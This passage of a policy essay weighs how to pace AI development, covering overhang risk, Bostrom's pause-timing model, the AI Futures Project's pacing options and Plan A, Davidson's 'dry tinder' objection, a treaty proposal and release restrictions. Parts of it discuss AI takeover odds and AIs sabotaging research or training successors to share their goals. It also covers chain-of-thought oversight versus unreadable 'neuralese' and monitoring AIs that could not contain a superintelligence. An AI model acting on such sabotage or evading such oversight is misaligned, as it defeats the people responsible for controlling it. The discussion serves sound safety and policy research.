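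The philosopher Nick Bostrom did a similar calculation in 2026 that counts only the interests of people alive today. He concluded, in Carlsmith's account, that a slowdown of a few years at most would be good for them. Their results differ partly because Bostrom puts the annual risk of death at 2.5 percent, assuming people have 40 years left on average. Carlsmith suspects this is too high, and he also gives great weight to future generations. As Carlsmith presents them, neither calculation includes a rebound. Adding one would reduce the benefit of a pause but also its harm, because if developers caught up quickly, cures would arrive nearly as soon as they would have without the pause.

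Carlsmith expects better methods to limit how long restraint can last. He cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's compute would take a little over two years to catch up with a leader that had stopped. With a hundredth of the compute, it would take about four and a half years. The secret project might be slower than this if it had few chips for experiments, or faster if it used AI to do its research. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition of countries could hold back dangerous AI for at least a few years by controlling compute, especially if it lowered the permitted amount as methods improved. Those years would also be the most valuable ones for safety research.

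Carlsmith thinks rival countries may have a better chance of agreeing to this than they would in a prisoner's dilemma, to which the race is often compared and in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Suppose a government believes that the chance of extinction is 50 percent if it rushes and builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if both go slowly. If the rival is rushing, the government has good reason to rush too. But if the rival is holding back, rushing would raise the chance of extinction from 10 to 50 percent, and winning may not be worth that. Restraint could then be stable once both sides expected it. This reasoning fails if one government doesn't believe in the danger.

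The hardest part of an agreement might be deciding when development can continue. Inspectors from several countries would have to study a company's methods to judge whether its next system was safe. If they leaked what they learned, they would help any secret projects catch up, which would shorten the pause. Carlsmith worries most that international restraint might concentrate power in whoever enforces it, and also that democracies could lose their lead. He thinks people could still learn things that tip the balance against restraint.

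### Partial pauses leave the demand for chips

Much of the reply to the overhang objection assumes that a pause reduces demand for everything that goes into AI. That would be true if governments stopped all work on more capable AI and the investment in it. The 2023 essay *We're Not Ready* would favor such a pause if everyone shared its author's view of the risks, but expresses less certainty about whether a "partial pause" would be good. Governments seem more likely to choose a partial pause, such as a cap on the largest training runs.

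Under such a cap, customers would keep using existing models, and companies would keep buying chips to serve them. Several commenters on *Against "argument from overhang risk"* made this objection. One estimated that a pause limited to the largest models would leave "90% of the problem" with overhang, because chips and methods would improve almost as fast as before. Another pointed out that chip companies have multi-year commitments, and that people would be unlikely to avoid the field unless they expected a stop to last. Meanwhile, new companies could learn what the leaders already know, so more of them might be ready to race when the cap ended.

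Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, argues that slower progress would also be strategically useful to the leaders because it would give them time to reduce overhangs that their own model advances have caused. Presumably that means getting more use out of their existing models, which takes chips.

One commenter estimated the effect of a three-year pause. Three new generations of chips, each four times as good as the last, would make a dollar's worth of computing 64 times as powerful. Better methods would contribute at least another factor of 64, and if companies doubled their spending every year, that would contribute a factor of eight. Multiplied together, these come to a factor of about 32,000.

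This is probably much too high. At Belrose's rate, chips would get only about 2.3 times better per dollar in three years, and methods that halve the compute requirement every eight months would cut it by a factor of about 23. With the same growth in spending, the combined factor is roughly 400. Developers would have made the same gains without a pause, but gradually. Still, a factor of 400 is a very large step to take at once, and anyone arguing for restraint has to explain why developers couldn't take most of it.

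The essay's answer relies partly on the chip shortage of 2023, which it treats as very strong evidence that a pause wouldn't produce a sharp jump. It argues that manufacturers who were cautious about expanding during a boom would be even more cautious if their largest customers bought less. The commenter drew the opposite conclusion, which seems right for a partial pause. If developers lack chips, two or three years of deliveries will give them what they need for a jump. Manufacturers would slow down only if orders fell, and a company that can sell everything its chips produce has little reason to order fewer.

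## The case for saving restraint until late

If a partial pause today would mostly let chips accumulate, developers could instead continue at full speed and slow down when dangerous AI is close. People who hold this view think the timing of a restraint matters more than its length. Some of them call the period just before the first critical systems go into use "crunch time", which is roughly Calero's critical window, and think a month then is worth far more than a month several years earlier.

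One reason to save restraint until late is that researchers and legislators get more done when the dangerous systems are close, which is also the reason behind the argument for a slow takeoff. By then a company also knows which system it has to make safe, and extra time lets it accept a slower or more expensive design. The AI Futures Project adds that going too fast is riskier late in an intelligence explosion than early.

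### Spending a lead

Suppose the leading company is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If it pauses for six months now, the rival catches up. When the first dangerous system is close, the leader can't pause again without falling behind, and a more careless company may build that system first. If the leader had kept its six-month lead, it could have paused then and still finished first. The same reasoning applies to a group of companies that agree to slow down while others keep going.

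Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calls this burning a lead. He finds it a relatively attractive kind of pause because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he notes that it is unclear who is ahead, and that any lead amounts to a few months.

A lead between countries may not be a fixed number of months. The AI Futures Project puts America's lead over China at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. Much of China's progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using American methods, so it would slow down too. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a piece for the research group Forethought, that the real American advantage is having about nine times China's AI compute. As AI takes over more of the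 research, research speed depends increasingly on compute, so a country with more compute could win back some of the months it had given up. This depends on China not getting the chips some other way.

Going at full speed doesn't necessarily protect a lead either. The project says that American companies are far from able to keep out a foreign government's hackers. If they race to superhuman AI, China might steal their models almost immediately. Moving more slowly while urgently improving security could leave the United States further ahead when it matters.

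### Four ways to slow down

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed four options for American regulation. It would generally start with the simplest and work toward options that are better but harder to carry out, choosing only one of the second and third.

The simplest is the pause during which companies spend all their compute on serving customers. It adds all its time at whatever capability level the best models have reached when it begins, and none at any level after that. The project sees it as a stopgap until rules are ready under which training can resume, and might skip it if catastrophic capabilities seem far enough away. Starting late doesn't remove the overhang problem, because developers would then use whatever had piled up at the most dangerous levels. (Gan has modeled this by comparing early and late pauses.)

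Under the second option, companies would have to spend at least 70 percent of their compute on outside customers and at least 25 percent on safety research. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so the project would make companies publish the code and results of their safety work. A company that used the safety share to improve its models would then be paying for research its competitors could use. The safety share would start at about 5 percent and rise once the publication rules worked.

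Fixed shares like these add most of their time at fairly low capability levels, which the project admits is "the opposite of what we want". This happens because research speeds up as AI improves. In an example from Larsen and Dean, a company spends 64 percent of its compute on capability research. The August shares would leave it 5 percent, and the project assumes that discoveries spilling over from safety work are worth another 5. With Gan's research elasticity of 0.5, a cut from 64 percent to 10 makes research about 2.5 times slower, so a step that used to take 30 days takes 76. In Gan's scenario, research is ten times as fast at the end of the takeoff period, so a step of the same size takes 3 days at full speed and about 8 under the rule. The rule therefore adds 46 days to the early step but only about 5 to the late one. Regulators could correct for this by tightening the shares as capability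 rises, and the project wants the government to measure unreleased models and adjust the minimums.

Where the safety compute comes from also matters. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, finds that taking it from customers does not delay later capabilities, as taking it from capability research would. If a full-speed takeoff has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, moving compute from customers to safety, mostly early on, lowers the chance to 51 percent in Gan's baseline case. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered it by less than one more percentage point. These results depend on assumed returns to safety research, but in the model companies get most of the benefit without delaying capabilities, early or late.

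The third option is a rule that companies may do AI research only with models at least nine months old. While AI improves slowly, a nine-month-old model is nearly as good as the newest one, so the rule slows research only a little. When AI improves quickly, the old model is far behind, and the rule slows research much more. Compared with fixed shares, the rule therefore allows faster progress at low capability levels but slower progress at high ones. It also has little effect if a software intelligence explosion never happens, which might make it acceptable to people who doubt that one will. And it postpones the point at which an AI could sabotage research or train its successor to share its own goals.

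Shorter lags seem to delay superintelligence only modestly. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the project's latest takeoff model with the waiting period that Amodei proposes. They also found that a 14-day wait, which Anthropic has committed to, would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep using their current best model, which is only slightly worse than the new one. A nine-month gap would slow researchers more, especially late in takeoff.

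The fourth option limits risk directly. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate how much existential risk each company's upcoming work will create, and the government would cap that risk at, say, 1 percent a month. This would add time where the assessors see danger, which is probably late in AI development. Companies could move quickly through levels where they can show they are safe, and would have reason to choose safer designs even if those were ten times less efficient.

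The project illustrates the limit with its 1.5-year takeoff, which would carry a 75 percent chance of AI takeover at full speed. It supposes that regulation could reduce this to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three leading companies, that allows roughly 1 percent risk per company per month. If all three used their full allowance, the total risk would be about 42 percent over 18 months and about 60 percent over 30 months. A monthly limit therefore has to get stricter if the takeoff gets longer, or the extra time adds risk.

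### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom's paper gives the most explicit calculation in favor of hurrying first and pausing later. He seeks to maximize the average remaining life expectancy of people alive today, which he assumes superintelligence would raise from 40 years to about 1,400 by keeping mortality at the level of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching increases life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent, since 3 percent of 1,400 years is about 40.

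Delay makes sense if safety research lowers the risk faster than people die while they wait. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after it (1/1,400), and *r* the continuous rate at which research reduces the risk. In the simplest version with delay, the best time to launch is when the remaining risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk every year, this comes to about 19 percent. Someone who starts at 20 percent risk should wait eight months, someone who starts at 50 percent should wait 9.4 years, and someone who starts at 5 percent should launch immediately. Very fast safety progress shortens the wait because the work is soon done, and very slow progress often shortens it also, because waiting reduces the risk so little.

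In a more elaborate version of Bostrom's model, safety work is most productive just after AGI arrives. Before then, researchers have to work on weaker systems, and one of his scenarios assumes that they remove 5 percent of the remaining risk each year. Once they have AGI, they get what he calls a "safety windfall". The rate rises to 70 percent a year for about four months, then drops to 25 percent for the following year. It returns to 5 percent for five years and is 2 percent after that.

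On these numbers, a month right after AGI arrives reduces risk about 23 times as much as a month before it, and a month in the following year reduces it five or six times as much. These ratios would easily support the argument that time during takeoff is worth several times as much as earlier time. But Bostrom chose the rates for illustration and did not measure them. His late months are also spent waiting with a finished system, whereas an overhang shortens the crossing time.

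The best pauses in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* follow from this pattern. In the scenario below, AGI is five years away by default, life after a successful launch is twice as good, and people discount the future by 3 percent a year. In the last column, developers can speed up as well as pause.

| Risk of catastrophe from launching today | Best pause after AGI arrives in five years | Best launch date if developers can also hurry |
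| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 3.6 months | 4.7 years before the default date |
| 20% | 9.4 months | 3.7 years before |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 3.7 years before |
| 80% | 2.2 years | 2.2 years after |
| 95% | 5.0 years | 5.0 years after |

With a starting risk of 20 percent, the ideal would be to have AGI immediately, study it for 1.3 years, and then launch. Bostrom summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". With a starting risk of 50 percent and AGI in five years, the risk at launch is still about 20 percent after the recommended pause. Launching then is still best in the model because people would go on dying of disease and old age during a longer pause.

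Bostrom's analysis leaves out a good deal, and he warns that it doesn't by itself support any particular policy. It gives no weight to the loss of all future generations, and it assumes that one decision-maker controls both dates and no rival forces the launch. For the question of overhangs, the most important omission is crossing time. In the model, AGI arrives on a certain date and its developers can then hold it still until they launch it, so nothing that built up earlier can make the passage faster. Bostrom separately lists overhangs and entrenched controls among the ways a pause could go wrong, but neither enters the calculation.

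### Recognizing the moment

A plan to slow down late depends on people recognizing when the time has come. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should start at roughly the Automated Coder, the point at which companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. No company will test that choice, so people will argue about whether the point has passed. The project warns that by the time they agree, AI may already have passed more dangerous milestones.

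Forecasts vary too widely to settle the matter. In August, the project members' median dates for the Automated Coder ranged from 2027 to 2030. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) reports the project's median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI as July 2027. ronbodkin's own model gives February 2029, because it assumes that AI is slow to learn to judge which research results will hold up in real use. With the project's faster rate for that skill, the same model gives June 2027. If the earlier dates are right, the compute cap that Larsen and Dean want from January 2027 would begin about six months before the end of the takeoff period, so it would hardly count as early restraint.

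Safety tests could replace a fixed launch date. Bostrom models weak tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its actual risk, so they can identify very risky systems but can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. In the five-year scenario, when nobody knows the initial risk, such tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lower the risk at launch from 20.2 percent to 17.3. The tests help only if the people in charge are willing to change their plans based on the results.

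The AI Futures Project has become more doubtful about this. In August it called the limit set by outside assessors its best guess at the ideal system. In November, one of its writers turned against using that approach for now. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares it to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. The brakes may work less well than expected, even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is. Westover also thinks that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to show that a model that could do serious harm is safe. Assessors would have to rely on judgment while companies pressed them to say yes, and dangerous work might continue with official approval.

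Westover would begin restricting AI research immediately, with a cap on research compute, a six-month lag, or a ban on doing research with models made after January 2026. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) slightly prefer caps to lags but would ideally combine them, because a cap slows progress at once and a lag helps more in the long run. Combining them seems sensible when the date of takeoff is uncertain. If takeoff is near, the cap adds time when it is needed, and if it is further away, the lag will still be in place when progress speeds up.

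American and Chinese projects may also be about equally advanced when the decisive period begins, and whichever stopped alone would fall behind. Bostrom suggests the two countries might then suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centers are idle. Westover doubts governments could arrange this at the last minute. A company's promise to stop once AI becomes dangerous is hard to believe, whereas slowing down now requires a sacrifice and therefore shows that the company is serious.

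### Rules without practice

Leicht expects governments to try pacing before long, and thinks they will adopt a flawed version when they are frightened unless someone works out now how to enforce it. The AI Futures Project wants trials of all four options for a similar reason, starting with a safety share of 5 to 20 percent. Trials would train auditors, reveal loopholes and set a precedent. Lifland values Anthropic's 14-day wait partly as practice.

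Practice can also go badly. Bostrom worries that if a pause comes too early, people will conclude it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped. KatjaGrace (2026) disagrees with such caution in *Live disagreements with people around me*. She thinks it is far more important to stop dangerous AI soon than to make sure nobody stops too much, and she sees little risk that a halt would last for an extremely long time.

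Bostrom's worry applies mainly to a full pause, which is expensive and conspicuous. A safety share of 5 percent would use up little of a company's lead and let few chips accumulate. It would also give regulators some experience before they had to impose a share of 25 percent.

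## How the answer depends on which input is held back

Two pauses that start on the same day and last equally long can end very differently if one holds back chips and the other holds back methods. Suppose each restraint below works as intended for several years and then suddenly ends.

| What people hold back | What keeps growing | What happens at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Methods, while factories go on making chips | Chips and data centers, plus methods that researchers have found but may not use | Research resumes on far more chips, and developers can apply the unused methods at once |
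| Chips, while research goes on | Methods, which developers apply as they find them | Little at first, because new factories take years to build |
| Both | Mainly secret projects and ideas in neighboring fields | A slow restart if the factories and teams are gone, a fast one if the chips have been serving customers |
| Release, while development goes on | Everything inside the company | The public sees a jump in capability, but the developer does not |

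Holding back methods while the supply of chips grows leaves the largest overhang. Perhaps the most detailed plan for slowing AI does this by design.

### More chips, mostly the same methods

Plan A is the AI Futures Project's scenario in which superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who helped with the scenario, describes the steps. The American and Chinese governments first take joint control of new AI chips and track down about 98.5 percent of the existing ones. The chips go into data centers that inspectors from both countries can audit. From the early 2030s, companies train stronger models under a capability ceiling, which both governments raise at the same pace. The ceiling stops rising in the mid-2030s, at about the level of the top human experts. Vast numbers of these AIs then spend years on alignment, the problem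 of making an AI reliably pursue the goals people intend. Around 2040, if people are confident in the result, they entrust the AIs with a few powers, such as control over nuclear weapons, and development continues to superintelligence.

Plan A's deal would begin on the brink of an intelligence explosion, so hardly any of the extra decade would come before the takeoff period. The ceiling lengthens the transition from the Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI, and the pause adds time at that level. The plan is weakest in the next stage, from top-expert AI to superintelligence, which could go extremely fast if the deal collapsed.

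One reason to rely on chips anyway is that capability gained from more compute may be easier to oversee. Today's reasoning models write out their intermediate steps in ordinary language, and this *chain of thought* lets people and other AIs check what a model is planning. A developer who wants more capability can train a bigger model of the same kind, or can look for a more efficient design. One candidate is *neuralese*, in which a model passes long lists of numbers to itself instead of words, and nobody can simply read those. Companies under Plan A would have no reason to rush toward unreadable reasoning, according to Astral Codex Ten, because safety would count for more than racing. (A readable chain of thought helps only if it reflects what the model is actually doing.)

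Methods also spread more easily than chips, because a secret project can copy an algorithm from a paper or a stolen file but can't copy a data center. In the discussion of its announcement, the AI Futures Project gives this as one of the main reasons for getting capability from compute, since a secret project then gains much less from other people's progress. In one branch of the scenario, China hides the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip used as a common unit, while the whole world has about 200 million at the start of 2029.

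A member of the Plan A project, commenting on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), put the chance that a secret project reaches Top-Expert-Dominating AI undetected before 2040 at around 10 percent, and the chance that the deal dissolves or seriously weakens by then at more like 50 percent. Relying on limits to chips therefore protects against a secret project but makes the deal's collapse, the more likely failure, more dangerous. That could still be the right choice, because a secret project would presumably be more likely to succeed undetected if capability came mostly from methods that anyone can copy.

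Plan A would also require companies to publish how they train their models. The project expects this to slow the improvement of methods rather than speed it up, because a company can't profit much from a discovery that its competitors get for free. The plan isn't meant to stop that improvement completely, since alignment research probably can't succeed without improving methods along the way.

Commenters on the announcement doubted that publication would slow anything. One pointed out that Google openly published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and that most progress in AI has come from researchers sharing their results. Another reported that a member of the project had since accepted on a podcast that regulators would have to do most of the slowing.

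One skeptical commenter guessed that rules limiting new methods couldn't slow progress by more than a factor of two. The commenter imagined an Indian company publishing a paper about a training dataset that supposedly just makes its model more pleasant to use. Academics notice that the model also seems smarter, but the paper is too vague for them to fully reconstruct what the company did. By the time American regulators have talked to Indian ones, several other companies have probably copied something like it, nothing terrible has happened, and no president wants a diplomatic fight over it. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* offers some support for this skepticism. It reports that many past improvements to language models helped more at larger scale, and calls this moderate evidence that limits on methods won't work without limits on compute. If so, Plan A's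 growing stock of chips would keep making new methods more valuable and more tempting to use.

### Dry tinder

The best-known objection to Plan A assumes that the limits on methods work. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, made it in the organization's July 2026 piece *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. He compares the plan to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then builds huge structures of dry tinder to study the fire.

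Under Plan A, compute grows about fivefold a year until 2033 and more slowly after that. The world would have about 100 times as much compute at the start of 2033 as in 2030, and about 10,000 times as much by 2040. Davidson uses the AI Futures Project's own estimate that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion would therefore be about 25 times as fast (5 × 5) at the start of 2033 as in 2030, and about 600 times as fast (5 × 5 × 5 × 5) by 2040.

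| When the deal breaks down | Compute relative to 2030 | Speed relative to 2030 | Length of an explosion that would have taken a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 12 months |
| Start of 2033 | About 100 | 25 | About 2 weeks |
| 2040 | About 10,000 | About 600 | About 14 hours |

The figure for 2040 is rough because the project gives a range for the growth of compute after 2033. The low end would leave a day and a half, and the high end about five hours. With Gan's research elasticity of 0.5 (Davidson's rule implies about 0.7), the year would shrink to five weeks in 2033 and to just under four days in 2040. Governments would struggle to respond in any of these cases.

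Unused methods would pile up too, because researchers could keep finding new ones while a joint body called the Consortium decided which were too dangerous to use. Anyone who broke the deal could start using all the forbidden methods almost immediately. Meanwhile, more and more companies and countries would own enough chips to attempt an intelligence explosion. Davidson thinks this could make the pause unstable. If one project could secretly reach superintelligence within a week and overpower everyone else, its rivals would be tempted to try it first.

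How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without the deal. Davidson notes that if an intelligence explosion is 99 percent likely to kill everyone anyway, making it a hundred times faster can't make things much worse. But suppose the risk of extinction is 10 percent, and developers would have too few chips for an explosion in 2030. Plan A would then supply the chips, and a breakdown of the deal could cause an explosion that would never have happened otherwise.

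Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, is much closer to the first view. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), he said that under current conditions AIs would more likely than not turn on people. He put the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15 percent. By his estimates, the plan is a large improvement even with the overhang. Someone who puts the risk of the present course at 10 percent would presumably also put Plan A's risk below 15 percent, but would expect the plan to reduce risk much less, and it might well increase it.

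### Can a year of research fit into a day?

Some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, which limits how much extra chips can speed up research. Davidson's calculation leaves out this limit and assumes that research keeps getting faster indefinitely as chips are added.

Even a small amount of serial time can make the explosion much longer. Suppose that 5 percent of the one-year explosion, or about 18 days, is steps that nobody can shorten, and that the rest speeds up as Davidson calculates. The explosion would then last about 32 days in 2033 instead of two weeks, and about 19 days in 2040 instead of 14 hours. If only 1 percent can't be shortened, the explosion would still last more than four days in 2040.

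Nobody knows the right percentage. Larger clusters can shorten some training runs, and clever AIs might find ways around slow experiments, perhaps by predicting their results. But it would be surprising if they got around every slow step immediately, so the 14-hour figure is probably much too low. The objection still holds in a weaker form, because 19 days is still very short compared with a year, and a government that noticed the explosion halfway through would have nine days left.

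The calculation also assumes that the whole year of progress is still to come. By the mid-2030s, companies under Plan A would already have reached Top-Expert-Dominating AI, slowly and with inspectors watching. A breakdown in 2040 would compress only the remaining progress, and people would have had several years to get used to the earlier changes. Unfortunately, the remaining progress would be the most dangerous part. While AIs are no smarter than top human experts, Plan A mostly relies on guarded data centers and on other AIs that watch for suspicious behavior. Astral Codex Ten accepts that none of these safeguards could contain a true superintelligence.

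### What the extra chips are for

In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo himself raised the overhang, saying that if the agreement broke down, developers would race with perhaps ten or even a hundred times the compute they would otherwise have had. He therefore wants progress to be reversible, with each side able to destroy the other's new data centers if the deal fails. A hundredfold increase fits a breakdown around 2033. By Davidson's count, a breakdown in 2040 would leave a hundred times more compute than one in 2033.

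The AI Futures Project thinks progress should come mostly from chips, but only under a reversible deal like Plan A. A country that copied only half the plan, restricting new methods while companies kept building data centers, would get the overhang with no way to undo it.

The project accepts the overhang because the chips would run AI safety researchers in the meantime. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that if only humans did the research, even a decade probably wouldn't be enough to solve alignment. He finds it plausible that a billion AI researchers, thinking at 100 times human speed and honestly trying to help, could solve it in a few years. Having fewer chips would make a collapse of the deal less dangerous, but it would also mean less safety research while the deal lasted. The choice therefore depends on how long someone expects the deal to last. They should want many chips if they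 expect it to hold until the work is finished, but few if they expect it to fail in three years.

The chips would also change the balance between countries. According to Forethought, the United States' share of compute falls from 80 percent before the deal to 35 percent in 2040, while China's rises from 8 to 20 percent and the rest of the world's from 12 to 45 percent. America's advantage over China shrinks from tenfold to less than twofold, and published methods remove most of the advantage that remains. Davidson fears that if the deal then failed and a race began, China might win it and a single dictator might rule the world. He doesn't think this risk outweighs the plan's benefits, and Plan A's supporters could answer that China has little reason to sign a deal that keeps it far behind.

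### Holding chips instead

Davidson's alternative reverses the plan. Governments would ban new data centers and chip factories, while companies slowly made AI more capable by improving its methods. Each improvement would be used as it came, so much less potential for a sudden jump in capability would have built up by the time the arrangement ended. In takeoff terms, this adds crossing time because capability keeps rising, but more slowly. People could still stop at any level they found worrying.

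He argues that this keeps options open. It is hard to know yet whether inspectors can reliably detect cheating, whether governments can eliminate secret projects, or whether anyone can align a model that thinks in neuralese. People will know more in a few years. If they begin with better methods and find that they can't trust the resulting models, they can go back to building data centers, though it will take a while. But if they begin with data centers and find that they can't stop a cheat in time, they will have to destroy enormously expensive chips and factories, and the owners will resist.

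This argument works well for hardware but less well for methods. A government can't make researchers forget an algorithm, and nobody can take back a dangerous one once it leaks. A government can easily lift a ban on factories, but companies will keep what they learned under it.

Whether a limit on chips would slow progress enough is a separate question. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement, who had worked on the plan's website, thought that in many scenarios heavy restrictions on compute would add 15 to 30 years without any attempt to stop research on methods. The commenter called this "Plan A*", and the project replied that it was one of about five plans that could compete with its own. Limiting chips has the advantage of also slowing research on methods, to the extent that this research needs large experiments, as *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* assumes.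 Limiting research on methods has no comparable effect on chips, because customers keep buying them to run existing models.

But the paper's model leaves out a software intelligence explosion, the case in which limiting chips would help least. If AIs can rapidly improve their own methods on the chips the world already has, closing the chip factories in 2030 won't stop them. Davidson's alternative would therefore need limits on research too, and regulators would have the same trouble telling harmless improvements from dangerous ones. But they wouldn't also have to deal with a growing stock of chips, which makes each mistake worse.

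It also has two drawbacks that Davidson takes seriously. One is that AI may be harder to oversee. Without more chips, companies would have to get capability out of smaller, more efficient models, which may think in neuralese. He calls this "a big deal", but answers that developers will eventually have to learn to align such models or accept a permanent ban on a method that everybody knows would work. Under his proposal, they would learn with the help of AIs that are easy to oversee, though weaker than those Plan A would provide.

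The other drawback is that new methods can leak to secret projects. Suppose a government hides 1.5 percent of the world's chips, the share that Plan A's inspectors might miss. If everyone else's compute grows ten-thousandfold, the hidden chips become a negligible fraction of the total. But if nobody adds chips, they remain 1.5 percent (apart from those that break), and the secret project can copy every method that leaks. Davidson suggests improving security and favoring methods that work only at very large scale or only on legal projects' specialized hardware. These measures might help a good deal, but companies would have to consider how easily a method could be stolen, which would sometimes mean passing up the best one.

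Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer and suspects that the AI Futures Project isn't either. He leans toward starting with methods, which seems reasonable if the deal is as likely to fail as the project thinks. The case for starting with chips is stronger if inspectors are good at their job, or if neuralese is very hard to align.

### Holding both

The people most determined to stop superintelligence want to restrict chips and research together. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty to do this. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to be fatal. The treaty would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would require approval and monitoring for training that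 uses between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training below 10²² would be unrestricted. To make these limits enforceable, the treaty would also ban keeping more than 16 H100 chips or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, together outside a monitored facility.

The draft also bans research that leads toward superintelligence, which its writers regret but consider necessary. AI improves through more compute and better algorithms, so if a treaty limits only one, capability keeps growing through the other. The writers cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three every year, close to the halving every eight months that Carlsmith uses.

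At that rate, a limit on training would soon become ineffective. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the legal maximum. If the trend continued, somebody could train an equally good model within the maximum after about 15 months. After about five and a half years, training one would take fewer than 10²² operations, which is few enough that nobody would need permission. Governments could keep lowering the limits, but they would have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips, and eventually ordinary people's computers.

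Progress can also come in leaps. According to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer alone cut the compute requirement about sevenfold, which is nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. Another leap like that might leave little time to adjust the limits. A very different approach to AI might need so little compute that the limits would never apply to it.

The draft argues that a ban on research is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for it. Governments would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence services, and inspectors would check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods. This argument may have been more convincing in November 2025 than it is now, because it assumes that the halt comes before AI can do much of the research. After that, governments would also have to control what people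 do with finished models. If Amodei is right that AI has been speeding up its own development since the summer of 2026, the time for such a halt may already be running out.

Even this treaty would let factories keep making chips, provided that governments tracked them, and let people keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues accept the risk that a country could break out quickly with the chips it already has. They think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments dismantled the chips and the factories too.

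A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed that governments destroy a large part of the world's AI chips, along with chip factories and their equipment, and disperse the teams that know how to build more. The commenter guessed that rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years, during which diplomats could revive the agreement. A member of the project thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried about secret projects. A hidden stock of 100,000 old chips is of little use when there are billions of newer ones, but it could be decisive in a world with hardly any others, especially if the people running it spent ten years improving their methods. The commenter answered that spies would probably find the project, and that countries willing to wreck their own chip industry would certainly be willing to bomb someone else's.

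Restraining both inputs leaves the smallest overhang for those who comply. But cheaters also gain the most under this kind of restraint, and it is by far the hardest to get governments to accept.

### Holding only the release

A government can instead restrict who may use the finished model, while leaving chips, methods and training alone. This widens the release gap without building up an overhang, and it gives people without access less time to adapt.

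Keeping a developer from offering customers its best model might speed the developer up for a while, because some of the chips it bought to serve them may be free for research. Over a longer period, the lost sales would probably slow the developer down, because it would have less money for the next data center.

Kokotajlo objects to any large gap between the AI available to the public and the AI a company or government has. In his interview with Rodriguez and Cox, he said it would be much better for the world if AI companies automated other jobs first and "saved their own job for last". At present they do the opposite. Under Plan A, many companies in many countries would offer models of about the same strength, and anyone could find out how a company had trained its models.

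*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the project's reply to a critic, also argues that academics and independent researchers can look for a model's faults if many people can use it and see how it was developed, whereas only the staff can if it stays inside a laboratory. This adds to Altman's old argument that the public and legislators adapt best to technology they can already use. The reply also points out that governments already have a lot of power over releases, since an American president can use export controls to block a model and cut off the company's revenue.

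On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company returned to use on July 1. OpenAI agreed to a government request to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6. Lawfare described both cases in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) and argued that the United States now has a licensing system in practice, although a presidential order from the same month disclaims one.

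These delays were short. Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days. In *AI #176 Part 2*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he wrote about OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 on June 28, and he treats the release of GPT-5.6-Sol as fresh news around July 9, when Plan A came out. That suggests OpenAI's limited phase lasted perhaps a couple of weeks. A delay of this length can give officials time to test a model, but it hardly changes how long the public has to adapt. A rule about release also doesn't stop a company from training the next model.

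Anthropic had chosen a stricter limit itself in the spring, when it gave only selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. This is the strongest kind of case for holding a model back. If everyone gets such a model on the same day, attackers can use it at once, while the people who maintain important software need weeks or months to fix its weaknesses. Giving defenders the model first lets them start those repairs before attackers can use it.

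The Mythos case is also some evidence against the idea that governments adapt late when the public can't use a model. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* says that the US government's response to Mythos would have sounded fantastical a few months earlier. Officials reacted strongly to a model that few people had tried, because they knew what it could do. But they knew this only because Anthropic announced the model. If a company kept quiet about its best model, officials would know no more about it than the public. Mythos also taught ordinary people little about how AI would affect their work.

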